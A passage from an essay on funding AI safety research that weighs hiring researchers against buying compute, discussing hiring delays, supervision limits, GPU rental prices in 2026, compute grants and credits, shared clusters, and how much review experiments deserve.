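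The gains can be even larger for a team that has done no such engineering. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of recording a large model's activity on 3 billion tokens, which takes about a year of GPU time at 100 tokens a second and less than two days at 20,000.

The manager's figure of 15 percent for doubling the number of researchers doesn't account for this, because it is an average over the kind of people the team already employs. But if someone on the team can install a faster tool in a week, the team doesn't need to hire anyone for it, and GPUs are again the best use of the money.

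### Delays, prices and mentors

The results in the table are for a new researcher who starts immediately and works at full speed. Suppose instead that the evaluation team takes four months to hire someone, and that for the next four months the new researcher works at half speed while a colleague spends a tenth of her time mentoring. In the first year, researcher time would then rise by 9 percent instead of 20, and progress by 5 percent instead of 11. API access would look better than hiring, because it would raise progress by 8 percent.

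The team would also save $100,000 in salary while the post was empty. Spending that on API access in the meantime would raise its progress for the year by 9 percent. A group that has decided to hire can therefore spend the unused salary on compute until the post is filled, if its grant allows this.

Mistakes in hiring are harder to correct than mistakes in buying compute. In the MATS interviews, organizations said they couldn't risk a bad hire when so few people had time to supervise. Some suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, though this would produce less research. At $300,000 a year, a four-week trial costs about $23,000.

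Supervision may limit hiring more than salaries do, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors. Adding a sixth junior might leave the other five with less guidance.

In that case, the best hire may be someone who does no research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and that a good head of operations might make it possible to hire several more researchers.

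Compute is easier to cut than staff, at least in theory. A team can stop using an API at the end of any month, but renting GPUs was much less flexible in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that half the providers the company asked for 64 H100s or similar chips had none. Most large GPU providers preferred contracts of at least a year. Signing one commits a group about as firmly as hiring someone for a year.

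Prices can also change whether money should go to hiring or compute. Renting the same chip became more expensive in 2026, although computation has become much cheaper over the years. According to SemiAnalysis, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Rents for the newer H200 had risen by 160 percent since January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

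At $4.50 an hour, the interpretability team's $300,000 would rent fewer than eight extra GPUs instead of almost 14. Its gain would drop from 27 to 16 percent, still well ahead of the 4 percent from an ordinary hire. Renewal is a more serious risk. If the team had to renew its contract at $4.50 for the 32 GPUs it already uses, its yearly bill would rise by about $560,000, and the gift would cover only a little over half of the increase. A funder should ask when the contract ends before deciding how much new capacity to pay for.

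### General grants, compute grants and credits

A general grant lets the research group choose between hiring and compute, and the group usually knows more about its shortages than the funder does. But when money is tight, cutting the cloud bill is much less painful than dismissing a colleague, so a group may keep all its staff and leave them without enough compute to do their work.

A separate compute grant, like the one Epoch AI received from Coefficient Giving, protects against this. Such a grant is less restrictive if the group already buys compute with its own money, because it frees that money for other uses. The invented evaluation team could use a $150,000 compute grant to pay its existing API bill and spend the $150,000 it saved on salaries. The theorists would save only $15,000 from a $300,000 compute grant, and the other $285,000 would go to GPUs they have little use for.

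Restricted money can also encourage waste. If unspent compute money goes back to the funder, a group has reason to run any experiment that might be useful, even if the money would have done far more good as salary.

Donated credits have this problem too, and using them takes researchers' time. Google's award to MATS was worth an estimated $100,000 in credits. If a researcher who costs $300,000 a year spent five months on projects chosen mainly to use up that amount, the labor would cost $125,000. A group can avoid overvaluing credits by counting them at the price it would have paid in cash for the same access.

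Shared clusters deal with some of these problems. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has offered researchers free use of 256 A100 GPUs and a support team, according to its *Compute Cluster*. The team saves users some of the time that small groups spend managing their own servers, and sharing reduces idle time because different groups need the machines on different days. The cluster is only for research on the safety of machine learning systems.

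*Just Compute* outlines a much larger version, a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars to buy advanced chips for academics and other nonprofits. Its main appeal is that good researchers could work on large models without joining an AI company. However, an organization that can give away only compute can't help a group short of people, and researchers may choose questions that suit the free compute.

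Funders can also let applicants say what they need. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million over five months on a call for technical research proposals, open to anything from quick grants for API credits to the first funding for a new organization. Applicants may still ask for whatever they think the funder wants to pay for. They would have less reason to guess if the grant suggested a split between hiring and compute that recipients could change without permission. Recipients could also then adjust if GPU prices rose or a candidate turned down an offer.

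### Does compute get too little scrutiny?

The forum exchange about $50,000 experiments, described in the first section, included a complaint that compute gets less scrutiny than hiring. Organizations usually think about why they need a position before advertising it, but they may give an experiment much less thought, or none, even when it costs as much as months of salary. The reply was that these sums are small compared with what people cost, and that using $10,000 of compute would very rarely make a worthwhile safety project not worth doing.

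The reply is right for a project that needs $10,000 of compute. Three months of a researcher's time costs $75,000, so compute would be about an eighth of the total cost. If the project is in doubt, the main question is whether it is worth three months of the researcher's time. But the reply doesn't apply to the interpretability team, which spends $140,000 a year on compute for each researcher, or to a training run that lasts a few days and costs as much as a year's salary.

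The right amount of scrutiny for a planned experiment depends on what the scrutiny costs. If two colleagues each spend two hours discussing the experiment, at $150 an hour, the review costs $600.

| Cost of the experiment | Share of experiments a review must stop to pay for itself |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 30 percent |
| $10,000 | 6 percent, or 1 in 17 |
| $50,000 | 1.2 percent, or 1 in 83 |

Having two colleagues review a $50,000 experiment is worth the cost if it prevents a mistaken run at least once in 83 experiments. It very likely does, so the complaint is right about large runs. Reviewing each small experiment costs too much, but a lead should still check the monthly total, because forty experiments at $5,000 each cost $200,000.

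Hiring may not get as much scrutiny as the complaint assumes, either. Most of the scrutiny comes before the first day of work, but the salary continues year after year. A group that would question a $300,000 training run has equal reason to ask once a year whether each $300,000 position is still the best use of the money.

Another participant in the exchange would give very little extra philanthropic money to experiments, because AI companies already run many and experiments don't address the hardest parts of alignment. If that is right, hiring more people to design experiments would also be a mistake. This argument supports funding theory or conceptual work, but it gives an empirical group no reason to prefer researchers to GPUs.
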